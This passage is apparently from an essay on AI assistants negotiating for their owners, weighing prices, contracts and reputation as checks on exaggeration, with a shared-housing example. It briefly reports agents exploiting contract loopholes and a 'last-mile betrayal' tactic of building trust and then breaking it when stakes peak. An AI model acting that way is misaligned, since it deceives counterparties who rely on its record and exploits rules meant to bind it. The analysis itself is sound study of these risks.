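The incentive to exaggerate may do less harm after it moves if there are better checks on it. Prices are probably the best check for things that people can own separately, because people have to pay to back a strong claim. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. Customers did almost as well as possible when their agents could easily find the most suitable businesses, although longer lists of options made the results worse. The old objection that prices favour the rich remains, and richer people can now afford better negotiators as well.

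Assistants can also benefit people other than their owners, so an owner's gains don't have to make others worse off. According to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), when one participant in a multi-party negotiation declines to delegate to an AI, the others may receive worse offers too.

Contracts work when a court or platform can check whether somebody kept a promise. If Chloe pays Ana for a quiet Saturday and the band turns up anyway, Chloe can prove it and get her money back. But she can't sue Ana for overstating how much she would miss the rehearsal. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current models resist obvious attempts to exploit a contract, but warns that buyers' agents may still exploit loopholes.

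Reputation can discourage exaggeration when the same assistants deal with each other every week. If Ana's assistant calls every rehearsal vital, the others can keep count and stop believing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a way round this, "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and then breaks it when the stakes are highest. Albayaydh and Zhao add that switching an agent to a different model could change how it negotiates without any warning to the other side. A good record is therefore weak evidence of how a neighbour's assistant will behave just after an upgrade.

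Private choices are the only ones where loyalty removes the reason to exaggerate. For traded goods, it moves the incentive into markets, where prices and competition limit the damage, especially if there are many traders. Loyalty helps much less with shared decisions. The residents still need a rule for choosing between the film, the rehearsal and quiet study, and their assistants will be better than the residents were at finding its weaknesses. The yearly budget of 13 strong claims would still stop Ana's assistant from calling every Saturday urgent, but the assistant would save the claims for the weeks when they were most likely to win, so she would no longer run out by the end of March.
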